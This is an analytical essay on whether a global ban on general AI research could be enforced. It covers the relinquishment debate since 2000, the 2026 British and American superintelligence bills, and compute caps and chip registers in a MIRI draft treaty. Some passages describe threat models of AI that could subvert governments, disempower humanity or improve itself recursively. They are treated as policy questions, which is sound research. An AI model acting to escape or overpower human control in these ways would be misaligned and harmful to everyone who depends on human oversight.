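# Could a global ban on general AI research be enforced?

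## What a ban would forbid, and the argument that it would fail

General AI, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), means AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as playing chess or finding tumours on a scan. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people across nearly all intellectual tasks. A ban on general AI research would legally prohibit some part of the work that leads to such systems. It could be permanent or last until developers met a condition, such as showing that their systems were safe. A ban with a time limit is a moratorium. Relinquishment is an older and broader term for giving up a line of technology that people judge too dangerous.

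Most people who propose a ban fear that humans would lose control of AI more capable than themselves. For about as long as people have proposed bans, others have argued that a ban would fail. They say that too many people do the research for anyone to police it, and that its potential benefits are too great for everyone to give it up. They also say that agreements would break down, and that a world body with the power to stop the research might speed it up instead. This objection combines claims about computers, states and history, and a reader can accept some of them and reject others.

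### Four possible targets

How hard a ban would be to enforce depends a great deal on what it makes illegal.

A ban could forbid large training runs. Developers train a modern AI model with a program that adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until it performs well on a vast body of data. The model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A law can set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which training is monitored or forbidden. The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, relies heavily on such thresholds. Older proposals targeted hardware. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of ideas for handling dangerous AI, describes a plan by Anthony Berglas to outlaw more powerful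 processors and destroy existing ones. Berglas later told Sotala and Yampolskiy that he no longer thought this possible. The survey also cites the essayist Gwern Branwen, who argued that progress in chips depends on a few expensive factories, which regulators could easily find and nobody could build in secret.

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less training compute, which is called algorithmic progress. A law that covers only large training runs would leave them free to do this, and developers could then build more capable systems without crossing its compute threshold. For this reason, several proposals in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey would regulate research itself. Yampolskiy had suggested review boards like those that oversee medical research in universities, with powers ranging from supervising a project to banning it completely. The American judge Richard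 Posner wanted a federal board that could forbid research posing an undue risk to human survival. Grant Wilson outlined a treaty under which states would have to regulate or temporarily prohibit any line of research that a body of experts decided gave a "reasonable level of concern".

A third kind of law would leave research alone and restrict deployment, meaning the sale and use of finished systems. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, a working paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, stresses the difference between regulating development and regulating use. Governments already regulate the use of AI in hiring, lending and medical diagnosis, and he does not object to that. He objects that people assume rules on development would work because rules on use are clearly feasible. A ban on deployment would do little for anyone who fears the system itself, since a company could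 legally build it and keep it in-house.

Finally, a ban could forbid any attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the method or amount of hardware. Such a law is the easiest to write and comes closest to what its supporters care about, but it also leaves the most to officials' judgement. The same experiment might lead to a better translation program or to a more general mind, so an official would have to guess the researcher's purpose or predict the result.

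Whichever target lawmakers choose, a ban raises three separate questions: whether enough states would adopt it, whether they could enforce it, and whether it would do more good than harm. States might reject a ban that they could have enforced easily. A ban that some developers evaded might still be worth having, and a perfectly enforced ban might be a mistake if the systems it prevented would have been safe and would have cured diseases. Much of the literature moves from one of these questions to the next within a paragraph without distinguishing them.

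### How the objection developed

The modern dispute began with Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. In April 2000 he argued in the magazine *Wired* that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics shared a new danger, because their products might copy themselves and spread beyond anyone's control. Under robotics he included machines as intelligent as people, which he thought possible by 2030. He called for relinquishment of the most dangerous work, citing as a precedent the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. He expected verification, or checking that each party to an agreement complies, to require inspection on an unprecedented scale, along with an ethical oath for scientists. He also saw that checking gets harder the more closely forbidden work resembles permitted work, a point his critics have relied on ever since.

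The first replies to Joy disagreed with him in different ways. Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, thought he had overlooked the role of society. They recalled that enthusiasts in the 1950s had promised a nuclear reactor in every home, but protesters, worried neighbours, regulators and treaties then slowed nuclear power "to a crawl". Genetically modified crops had met similar trouble within a single year, when consumers boycotted them and Monsanto suspended its work on sterile seeds. Brown and Duguid used these examples to reassure readers that Joy's drastic remedy was unnecessary. The examples also weaken the view that restraint is hopeless, because in both cases people slowed a valuable technology without an airtight global ban. Much of the restraint came from social consensus, a shared willingness among researchers, firms, voters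 and governments to hold back, whether or not a law compels it. The comparison with AI is limited because people can see a reactor and refuse to buy modified food, but the public cannot see a training run. Brown and Duguid were also calm partly because they believed that robots could not learn in any significant way, which now looks mistaken.

In *Promise and Peril*, Ray Kurzweil (2000) took the dangers as seriously as Joy did, and by his own account had helped bring them to Joy's attention. But he rejected giving up whole fields of technology. He wrote that this would be "economic suicide" for companies and nations, and that the work would continue underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would gain a monopoly on deadly expertise. He did accept what he called fine-grained relinquishment, such as a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation,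 under which engineers would forgo devices able to replicate in the natural environment. He therefore objected to the breadth of Joy's proposal, and his argument leaves room for a narrow, clearly defined ban. A ban on general AI looks fine-grained because it forbids one kind of finished system, but if officials can enforce it only by controlling most of computer science, it is as broad as anything Joy asked for.

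Ten years later the legal scholar John McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, turned these replies into a case against any prohibition of AI research. He argued that if the United States gave up the technology alone, rogue nations would have a stronger incentive to develop it. A global agreement would face the obstacles that had defeated nuclear disarmament, and worse ones. A nuclear bomb requires few technologies and a great deal of infrastructure, whereas strong AI (his term for general AI) might come by many routes, some still undiscovered, and people could pursue it in a college or a garage. He doubted that a government could enforce a prohibition even on its own residents.

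McGinnis also gave four reasons why Joy's oath would fail. Many scientists would refuse to take it because they did not share Joy's forecasts. Governments would not let their scientists keep it, because computing is important to defence. Industry would pay scientists to ignore it. And even a sincere scientist could not tell in advance which discovery would advance AI.

McGinnis limited his verdict to "current technology and current geopolitics", a limit that matters most for his argument about garages. Sotala and Yampolskiy pointed out a few years later that cutting-edge research tends to need large investments, which even modest surveillance might detect. McGinnis's policy advice rests both on the difficulty of enforcement and on his view that the fear of uncontrollable machines is overblown. He wanted the government to fund "friendly" AI, designed not to harm people, through peer-reviewed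 grants like those for medical research. A reader who finds the danger more pressing could accept his argument about garages and still want to try a ban.

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, added the question of timing. They had a stake in the answer, because they were building a general AI system, OpenCog, and wanted such systems sooner rather than later. They divided the future into the periods before and after an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that makes it plain to the public and to policy makers that useful, human-level AI is possible in the short to medium term. The term refers to the Soviet satellite that startled the United States in 1957.

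Before such a moment, they argued, a ban would have to restrict products people already valued. They could not imagine the US government forcing search engines back to the quality of 1997, or an inspector stopping a hedge fund programmer from replacing an approved linear regression with better machine-learning code. They also could not find a distinction between narrow AI and early general AI that a law could use. About a dozen specialists had tried to devise tests for the difference at a workshop but reached no definite conclusion. If one country slowed down anyway, they argued, others would speed up to gain the economic benefit.

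Goertzel and Pitt argued that after a Sputnik moment for AI, the benefits would be obvious, some nations would continue the research whatever the others decided, and engineers would move faster than diplomats. They thought states might have time to build a treaty system like the one for nuclear weapons if the path to human-level AI ran into severe technical bottlenecks. Even then, they thought, a secret AI programme would be much harder to detect than a nuclear test. They also argued that a ban that states systematically violated could be "far riskier than no ban", because the research would move from cooperative developed countries to rogue ones, though they conceded that this move would slow the research somewhat.

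This argument mixes all of the separate questions about a ban. The authors conclude that governments are "very unlikely" to ban general AI explicitly, which is a forecast about adoption. Their remark that monitoring would be next to impossible concerns enforcement, and their warning about rogue nations concerns whether a ban would help. Each could be true while the others were false. Their exception makes the argument depend on the relative speed of diplomacy and engineering, so anything else that slowed the engineering for a while, such as a pause among the leading companies, might create the same opportunity. People could dispute whether a Sputnik moment has now happened, but 2026 looks more like the period after one than the period before, since American state legislators introduced some 370 AI-related measures this year, by Koonin's count.

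Sotala and Yampolskiy considered the same difficulties but reached a different conclusion. They accepted that no clear line divides safe from dangerous research, that a single uncooperative nation might be enough to cause a catastrophe, and that limits in one country might push others to hurry. They added a problem that earlier critics had mostly missed: rules work poorly when the people subject to them think they are foolish, so a regulator would have to persuade researchers as well as governments. In favour of enforcement, they reported Carl Shulman's suggestion that narrow AI could search surveillance data for signs of forbidden projects, and that machine inspectors could examine everything but pass on only evidence of violations, which would protect state secrets.

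The survey is "generally supportive of regulation". It notes that states have brought many technologies under international rules, and it describes an arms race in general AI as one of the worst outcomes possible. It rejects relinquishment because it finds no example of a general, multi-use technology that humanity has given up for good. China renounced seafaring in the 1400s and Japan gave up firearms in the 1600s, but China now has a navy and Japan fought in the Second World War. Western countries gave up the pesticide DDT and the refrigerant gases known as CFCs, but these had reasonable substitutes, and general AI probably has none. These are fair points against a permanent ban, but they barely apply to a temporary one. The survey itself classes Wilson's treaty, which could prohibit research for a time, as regulation.

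The most recent full statement of the objection is a June 2026 paper by Koonin, a physicist and former US under secretary for science. He argues from three constraints. The first is verification. He considers nuclear weapons the easiest to detect, since enrichment plants and test explosions leave physical traces. Biological weapons are harder, though companies that synthesise DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences and large trials need visible subjects. AI is the hardest, because the chips are on sale, the methods are published, and a finished model is a file that anyone can copy in seconds. The second constraint is self-interest. Koonin argues that states break agreements when keeping them no longer suits their interests, as he thinks the record on greenhouse gases shows. A treaty would therefore bind open democracies, whose compliance would be visible, while closed states could ignore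 it. The third constraint is the breadth of AI's benefits. Restraint on nuclear weapons required most countries to forgo a means of mass destruction, but restraint on AI would set oncologists, farmers and teachers against the policy, and he doubts that any government could resist them indefinitely.

Koonin's case for the first constraint is uneven. He says an outsider could not distinguish training a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on rented cloud computers from running a weather forecast. That may be true, but a ban on superintelligence would target much larger efforts, and he describes frontier development as concentrated in a few private companies. He does favour narrow prohibitions, such as those on AI that designs biological or chemical weapons or attacks the command systems of nuclear forces. He also notes that the historian Niall Ferguson, in another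 Hoover paper, draws the opposite lesson from the history of arms control and calls for a détente between the United States and China built on limits to AI.

### The argument in six premises

Put together from these authors, the objection runs as follows.

1. Nobody can define the forbidden work clearly enough for a law. Goertzel and Pitt make the fullest case, from the missing line between narrow and general AI.
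2. Nobody can reliably detect it. McGinnis relies on the garage, and Koonin on the absence of any physical trace.
3. The gains will tempt someone to defect, that is, to break the agreement, openly or in secret, while others keep it. All the critics since Kurzweil hold some version of this.
4. No acceptable penalty outweighs those gains. The critics mostly assume this. The nearest they come to arguing for it is McGinnis on Iran and North Korea, and Koonin's remark that nuclear controls worked only where the United States and its allies kept up pressure on particular states.
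5. Agreement to hold back weakens with time. This is Koonin's point about the constituencies for AI, and about the fate of climate treaties.
6. A failed ban is worse than none, because it backfires: it increases the forbidden work or makes it more dangerous. Kurzweil and Goertzel and Pitt both say so.

The claims about detection, temptation and penalties belong together, and a little arithmetic shows why. Imagine a state that is considering a covert project, meaning forbidden work that it hides from inspectors and foreign intelligence. It gains *G* if it finishes. If others catch it in time to stop it, it gains nothing and suffers a penalty *L*. Let *p* be the chance that they catch it. On average, cheating pays when

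(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*.

If the chance of detection is one in ten, a penalty will deter only if it is more than nine times as large as the prize. If the chance is one in two, the penalty has to exceed the prize, and if it is nine in ten, anything above a ninth of the prize is enough. Showing that general AI would be enormously valuable is therefore not enough to show that a ban is unenforceable, because good detection can make up for strong temptation. A ban can also survive poor detection if few actors want to cheat. A critic has to show that the same actor is tempted to cheat, hard to punish, and able to hide a project large enough to succeed.

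The model crudely treats the decision as a calmly calculated bet, but a government that expects to be conquered if it comes second may accept any odds. However, a leader who believes that nobody could control a superintelligence has much less reason to build one in secret, and for that leader *G* might be negative.

The claim about definition supports the claims about detection and punishment. If inspectors can visit a laboratory and still not know whether its work is legal, violations are harder to detect. They are also harder to punish, since the accused can always say the project was narrow AI. But the argument doesn't depend on this claim, because a state might exceed even a clearly defined compute threshold in a hidden data centre. The claim that agreement would fade doesn't show that a ban would fail in its first year. Critics need it to answer an opponent who has shown that a ban could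 hold at the start.

None of the first five premises shows that a ban would be unwise, because a law that some people break can still do more good than harm. To conclude that an unenforceable ban is unwise, the critic needs the sixth premise, or must at least show that the ban's harms would outweigh its benefits. A ban could also be unwise for reasons unrelated to enforcement. McGinnis thought that advanced AI would help governments foresee other disasters, and Koonin lists better diagnostics and faster drug development among its benefits. If the benefits are large and the danger small, a ban is a mistake even if everyone obeys it. Whether states would adopt a ban is a question of political forecasting, and the six premises bear on it only indirectly, since a government that expects others to cheat has less reason to sign.

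### Perfect and sufficient enforcement

Enforcement of a ban would be sufficient if it delayed dangerous systems for long enough to outweigh the ban's drawbacks. Critics who call a ban futile often expect perfect enforcement, which would stop every violation forever, as Sotala and Yampolskiy seem to when they ask for a technology relinquished "for good". Hardly any law meets that standard. Koonin himself says that nuclear controls slowed the spread of the bomb without preventing it, and he calls this a partial success. He describes the Chemical Weapons Convention as imperfect, partly violated and "not nothing", and holds it up as a model for the narrow AI agreements he supports.

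He could fairly reply that the more a ban makes people give up, the more it should have to achieve. A prohibition on AI-designed pathogens takes little from anyone, so it can be justified even if it achieves little, whereas a ban on frontier development would make people give up a great deal and would have to achieve more.

A harder objection to the lenient standard is that a single uncontrolled superintelligence might defeat the whole purpose of a ban, whereas one undetected murder does not defeat the law against murder. This is why Sotala and Yampolskiy worry about a single nation that stays outside. Defenders of a ban usually answer that a covert project should take longer than an open one, because it cannot recruit openly and has to work with whatever chips and people it can hide. Even Goertzel and Pitt grant some slowing. The length of the delay is an empirical question that depends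 on how much computing power dangerous systems require. A hidden project may lag by many years if they need a vast data centre, but the lag could be short if algorithmic progress brings them within reach of a modest cluster of computers.

Delaying general AI helps only if people use the extra time. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a strategy of advancing safety research faster than capability research, and a moratorium could give researchers time to do this. Koonin opposes broad restraint but wants public money for research into how AI models work inside, partly because it might make oversight easier later. It also matters who eventually builds general AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful developers would build it in five years with a 10% chance of catastrophe, but that under a leaky ban, reckless developers would build it in fifteen years with a 20% chance. The ban would then delay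 general AI by ten years and double the risk. For the ban to improve safety overall, researchers would have to use those ten years to find ways to cut the risk from the reckless project by more than half, and the people running that project would have to adopt them.

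## Whether the forbidden research can be defined

Officials cannot enforce a ban, even imperfectly, unless they know which work it forbids. Goertzel and Pitt doubted that any government could define this. They believed that narrow and general AI differ in kind, but they found it hard to turn that distinction into a test for what they called "proto-AGI", a system partway to human-level ability. They asked how intelligent a conversational search engine, a call-centre chatbot or a house-cleaning robot would have to be before a law should forbid it. Their own project, OpenCog, was similarly ambiguous. It aimed at general AI, but its learning modules also worked as narrow AI, and the team had developed some of them largely for that use. An inspector who read the code of one module would have learned little about the purpose of the whole project.

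The workshop at which a dozen specialists failed to agree on tests was the second attempt. An earlier one, funded by the US Naval Research Office, had made even less progress. The later group settled for a looser method, in which assessors put a system through several rigorous evaluations in different settings and then form an overall judgement. A licensing board might be able to use that method, but a criminal court could do little with it. The specialists' task was also harder than a legislator's, because they wanted a sound measure of progress towards human-level AI. A law can draw a somewhat arbitrary line, as a speed limit does, provided people can tell which side of it they are on.

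The boundary between narrow and general AI has also lost some of its importance since 2012. Goertzel and Pitt imagined officials looking for early signs of generality in products built for one job, but today's most capable systems are general by design. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee describes frontier AI as serving many purposes, while conventional tools perform a specific task. Lawmakers can therefore exempt narrow products such as chess programs and decide how capable general systems may become. That limit may be no easier to define, but fewer products would be close to it. The committee listed ten gaps in British safeguards, starting with the lack of definitions for harms and acceptable risks.

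### The bills of 2026

Legislators in Britain and the United States tried to write such definitions in September 2026.

Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, brought the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill to the Commons on 8 September as a ten-minute rule motion, in which a backbencher makes a short speech asking for leave to introduce a bill (UK Parliament, 2026). ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, wrote the text with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

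ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Sobel's version, as quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), has almost identical wording.

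Under the draft, anyone who developed such a system, intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk, could go to prison for life. A company could pay up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The draft also covers three kinds of "precursor". Ministers would have to monitor resources, starting with computing power. They would also have to prescribe precautions against improving four skills in AI systems: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. Finally, it would be a crime to pursue "accelerants", which are scientific goals that would bring superintelligence closer. The only accelerant the draft names is automated AI research.

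The bill has little prospect of becoming law. On the day of Sobel's motion, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government would not support the bill but was exploring narrower measures on national security. A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it, and the government replied that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Parliament scheduled the second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, for 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that the bill would go little further.

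British politicians have since turned to regulation instead. In November the Commons committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable and a regulator could pause high-risk training. In early December Burnham warned of AI that improves itself without human direction. He asked other countries to agree on four guardrails, listed in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. They include the power for humans to step in when AI goes wrong and independent checks on developers, but not a ban on superintelligence.

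In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives a two-part definition. The first part covers AI that shows, or could easily be modified to show, abilities that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The second covers systems able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing the US government. The penalties are up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

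By the time the sponsors introduced the bill, they were describing it differently. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". The earlier wording would forbid a system that is only as good as people at a broad range of tasks, which is general AI, while the later wording would forbid only a system that is better than people at most things. Two summaries of one bill, three weeks apart, therefore differ on whether general AI itself would be illegal, which suggests that the choice of words is a serious problem for legislators.

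The American bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and that both the Senate version (S. 5493) and the House version (H.R. 10538) were still in committee after the November elections. If they do not pass before the Congress ends in January 2027, they will lapse and have to be reintroduced. ControlAI has shown congressional offices a separate draft. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, its head, Miotti, describes this draft as a prohibition that would still allow other AI development for defence and competitiveness.

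### Outcome, ability, input and purpose

These bills combine four ways of identifying forbidden work, and each fails in different cases.

Some campaigners define the forbidden system by outcome, as whatever AI could lead to human extinction. A lawyer writing on the forum LessWrong attacked this approach in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025). If extinction is what triggers the law, nobody will be left to apply it. The lawyer wanted legislators to ban precursors, as they do elsewhere. European regulators can fine a company for poor data security without waiting for an intentional breach. American export law punishes the unlicensed supply of restricted software whatever the supplier intended. Nuclear agreements rely on measurable quantities, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, and do not forbid "whatever weapons might end humanity". (The plutonium figure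 is really the amount that inspectors use to judge how much missing material would matter, and no treaty sets it as a ceiling. But it does give them something to weigh.)

The word "can" in the British definition answers the logical part of this objection, because a prosecutor would have to show only that a system was able to overpower the state, not that it had done so. That would still be hard to prove, because nobody can safely test whether an AI system could neutralise an army, and experts would disagree about what smaller tests implied. In practice an outcome rule would take effect very late. It would catch almost no harmless work, but it would also miss nearly every step towards a dangerous system, which is why the draft needs its list of precursors.

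A rule based on ability takes effect once tests show what a system can do. This is before the harm but usually after training, since developers often learn what a model can do only by trying it. The American phrase about easy modification would extend the rule to abilities that a developer has not activated. The early American wording would ban an office assistant that followed instructions and matched its human colleagues, whether or not it endangered anyone. It would not cover a model that was poor at most tasks but excellent at breaking into computers, unless prosecutors could use the part about disempowering humanity.

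The lawyer preferred a law that names particular abilities, which might include autonomous replication, gathering resources on a large scale and systematic deception. ControlAI's four skills follow the same idea. Assessors can test for hacking more easily than for superiority "across most domains", but legitimate businesses want some of these skills too. A security firm may train a model to find holes in its customers' networks. The draft counts only what a system can do "independently", without meaningful human direction, but the firm may want its model to work that way because attacks can come when no staff are on duty.

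Rules on inputs, meaning training compute or chips, can take effect before training starts, and officials can count chips without knowing what they are for. This makes such rules attractive to governments, and the lawyer expected policymakers to choose them by default. The objection was that companies would "Goodhart" them, or satisfy the measure while defeating its purpose. An input limit restricts a very large model built only to translate or forecast the weather, but misses a dangerous model that needed less computing power. The limit also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. ControlAI's draft uses computing power only as a reason to investigate, and would have the largest suppliers keep a register of their customers, with the amounts and stated uses. The American bill would make computing power a condition of the pause, and the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research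 Institute goes further by setting numerical limits on training for whole countries.

A rule about the purpose or method of research can apply earliest, to a plan that nobody has carried out, and can cover work that needs little hardware. Courts already infer intentions when they try people for murder or fraud, and a company that tells investors it is building superintelligence has given evidence of its intentions. But a company can easily change what it tells investors, and a scientist may reach general AI while looking for something else. A rule about method avoids the question of motive. Casar told reporters that the American bill targets "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

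ControlAI's draft covers AI systems that choose research hypotheses, design or train other AI systems, or design specialised chips without a person specifying or approving the work before each important stage. Read literally, this could include software that tests thousands of model designs overnight to find a better speech recogniser for hearing aids. Because the rule concerns method, it would miss a team that built a dangerous system by hand. It would also give laboratories a reason to hire someone to approve every stage without reading the proposals.

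### A drug-design model that can plan

Suppose a small company trains a modest-sized model to design drugs. The model has to plan long sequences of laboratory steps, and the staff discover that it plans just as well in logistics and software.

The model is legal under an outcome definition because nobody could show that it can overpower a state. That is probably the right result for this model, but the definition also permits a more capable successor until someone can prove it is dangerous.

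The answer is less certain under an ability definition, because it depends on which tasks the assessor chooses. The planner would show broad ability on tasks that depend on planning, but very little in conversation, translation and law. An engineer might also be able to connect it to an ordinary language model in an afternoon, and the combination might match people at a broad range of tasks. Under the early American wording, lawyers could then argue over whether the planner alone was already illegal. The later wording would probably leave the planner legal.

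A compute threshold would not apply at all. The model is too small, so no official would have a reason to look at it.

If the law depends on purpose, a company can legally train an AI model to find drugs. It might then train a successor to plan better, because better planning helps find better drugs. Its purpose is still medical, but its engineers are now doing much the same work as a laboratory trying to build general AI.

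ControlAI's draft has provisions that would apply to a case like this. Planning is not one of the four skills it lists, but the precautions that ministers prescribe would have to cover abilities "reasonably liable to produce transferable gains" in those skills, and general planning fits that description well. Drug design is also close to a listed skill, developing dangerous technology, which includes chemical weapons. If an expert judged that the company's work had made the model meaningfully better at developing such weapons independently, a court would presume a substantial risk that the work could help to develop superintelligence. To prove recklessness, the prosecution would still have to show that the company had failed to consider the risk, or had carried on when a reasonable person would have stopped. Showing that the work was "an adjunct to research for other purposes" would not be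 a defence to a charge of intentional development.

A company that followed the prescribed precautions and stopped to reassess would probably be acting legally, but one that carried on regardless might be committing a crime that carries a life sentence. The exact line would depend on regulations that ministers had yet to write. They would have to justify each precaution to Parliament and review that justification at least every six months. Governments regulate medicines and chemicals in a similar way, which lets the rules change as the science does, but it means a chemist could not tell from the Act alone whether her project was legal.

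A legislature can therefore define some of the forbidden work. It can define a very large training run precisely, and it can describe a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence well enough to convict a company that announces one. Goertzel and Pitt's objection does hold for small projects with mixed purposes. An exact rule for these projects will often fail to cover dangerous work, and a rule broad enough to cover it will leave a great deal to officials' judgement. How much this matters depends on whether small projects could produce general AI. If only enormous training runs can, the hard cases are mostly harmless, and a law could leave them alone.

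### Whether a vague law would still deter

Supporters of a ban can also reply that a law does not have to be precise to work. Most researchers want careers, publications and the respect of their colleagues. If general AI research became a crime, university lawyers would refuse to approve projects that might be illegal, investors would look for safer ventures, and young scientists would choose other subjects. The law could slow the field before any prosecutor had won a case. McGinnis predicted that industry would pay scientists to ignore an oath, but scientists would be harder to persuade to break a criminal law, because their employer could not go to prison for them.

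Some researchers would welcome such a law. Staff at leading AI companies endorsed the American bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind whom the Los Angeles Times quotes in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Because they chose to sign, their endorsements are weak evidence of what most of their colleagues would do, but they show that a ban would have some supporters inside the laboratories, where evasion would have to take place.

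*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* predicts that companies would treat a vague ban as they treat tax law. Multinationals pay for advice on how close they can come to evasion, and by the lawyer's rough guess they avoid 80% of what the law was meant to make them do. Society can absorb the lost tax revenue, but the lawyer thought it could not tolerate companies mostly avoiding a ban on general AI. This prediction assumes a law like the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits the sale and use of certain systems but lets companies develop them internally, and relies mainly on fines. The British and American bills forbid development and threaten individuals with prison, which an executive cannot treat as a business expense.

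American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids. If Congress tried to frighten researchers with an imprecise offence and a 20-year sentence, the law might not survive its first serious prosecution. It might deter people until then, but the companies with the most to gain would also have the best lawyers to challenge it.

Vagueness would also deter some harmless or useful research. A university group without a legal department might abandon a harmless project that a large company would continue. Safety research could suffer too, because a scientist who trains a model to manipulate people in order to learn how to detect manipulation is improving one of the skills on ControlAI's list, and under the draft good intentions are no defence to a charge of intentional development. The drug company might decide it was safest never to test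 its model for planning, since finding that ability would bring new duties. To prevent this, the draft allows a court to find someone reckless for failing to consider the risk. For that to work, ministers would have to specify which tests a careful developer runs, and the tests would have to be cheap enough for a small company.

The deterrent works through publication, funding and reputation, so it is strongest in open research. It is much weaker in a secret government programme, where scientists do not expect to publish and their employer decides what is legal. ControlAI's draft would bind the Crown, so it would cover the British government's own laboratories, but a British law cannot deter scientists working in secret for another state.

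## Whether large training runs can be detected

Goertzel and Pitt wrote in 2012 that monitoring AI research would be next to impossible. They seem to have pictured the research as programming, much as McGinnis did when he wrote about garages. If a clever program on an office computer could produce general AI, the only evidence would be the code, and inspectors would have to read everyone's code to find it.

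The most capable systems have been trained on very large machines. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised AI chips. Nvidia's H100, the usual yardstick, draws 700 watts, so a site with 300,000 of them would need 210 megawatts before cooling. A site that size needs its own substation and high-voltage lines.

The chips also depend on very few companies, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, has around 90% of the market for the most advanced processors inside them, and probably only two or three plants can run the process that most of these chips use. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest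 circuits, and two or three firms dominate the supply of the fast memory that AI chips need. China is a partial exception, because its own supply chain has begun to produce notable AI chips. Barnett expects that tracking new chips would be considerably easier than finding those already sold. He thinks it unlikely that anyone will soon learn to make AI chips without enormous factories.

### The agreement drafted at MIRI

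Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose Technical Governance Team published their draft agreement in November 2025. Barnett helped draft it, so his later paper is not an independent check on the plan, although he is franker than most critics about how the plan could fail.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had proposed a worldwide limit on training compute two years earlier. It would have forbidden AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and regulated those above 10²¹. States would report where they kept large concentrations of AI hardware and meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits, which Miotti expected to fall as methods improved. The text commits states to a procedure for finding secret sites but leaves the creation of an inspectorate to later negotiations. It would also have banned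 the possession and use of systems above the cap, including GPT-4, which according to MIRI's *Summary* of its own agreement was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

The MIRI draft keeps the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP but applies it to new training, so people could keep using existing models. The drafters would have preferred to limit models' abilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training. The cap is slightly below the compute used for some of the better open models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the cap, and anyone can download many of them. The drafters saw no way to stop people using these models, but thought that states could stop people from extending them substantially. The draft sets a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models.

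Developers could train any model using less than 10²² FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they would first have to notify a new inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body, and show it all their code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. The inspectorate could request copies of the model during training and order a pause if its abilities looked worrying. It could also allow exceptions for work such as medical technology or self-driving cars, even above the 10²⁴ FLOP cap.

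To enforce these limits, inspectors would need to know where the chips were, so the next step is a register. Any set of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to a cluster that a well-funded university laboratory might own. Within 120 days each state would have to find these clusters, consolidate them in monitored buildings and list the location, type and quantity of the chips, with serial numbers where possible. It would update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction. Owners would keep their chips. A company with a large data centre could leave them in place, while the owner of a few hundred would send them to a shared facility and use them remotely, as cloud computing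 customers already do.

The 120-day deadline looks optimistic even by the drafters' own estimates. In an appendix, they expect authorities to start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. They allow two years for clusters of between 16 and 100 chips. For much of that time, some states would be in breach only because their police had not yet found every cluster.

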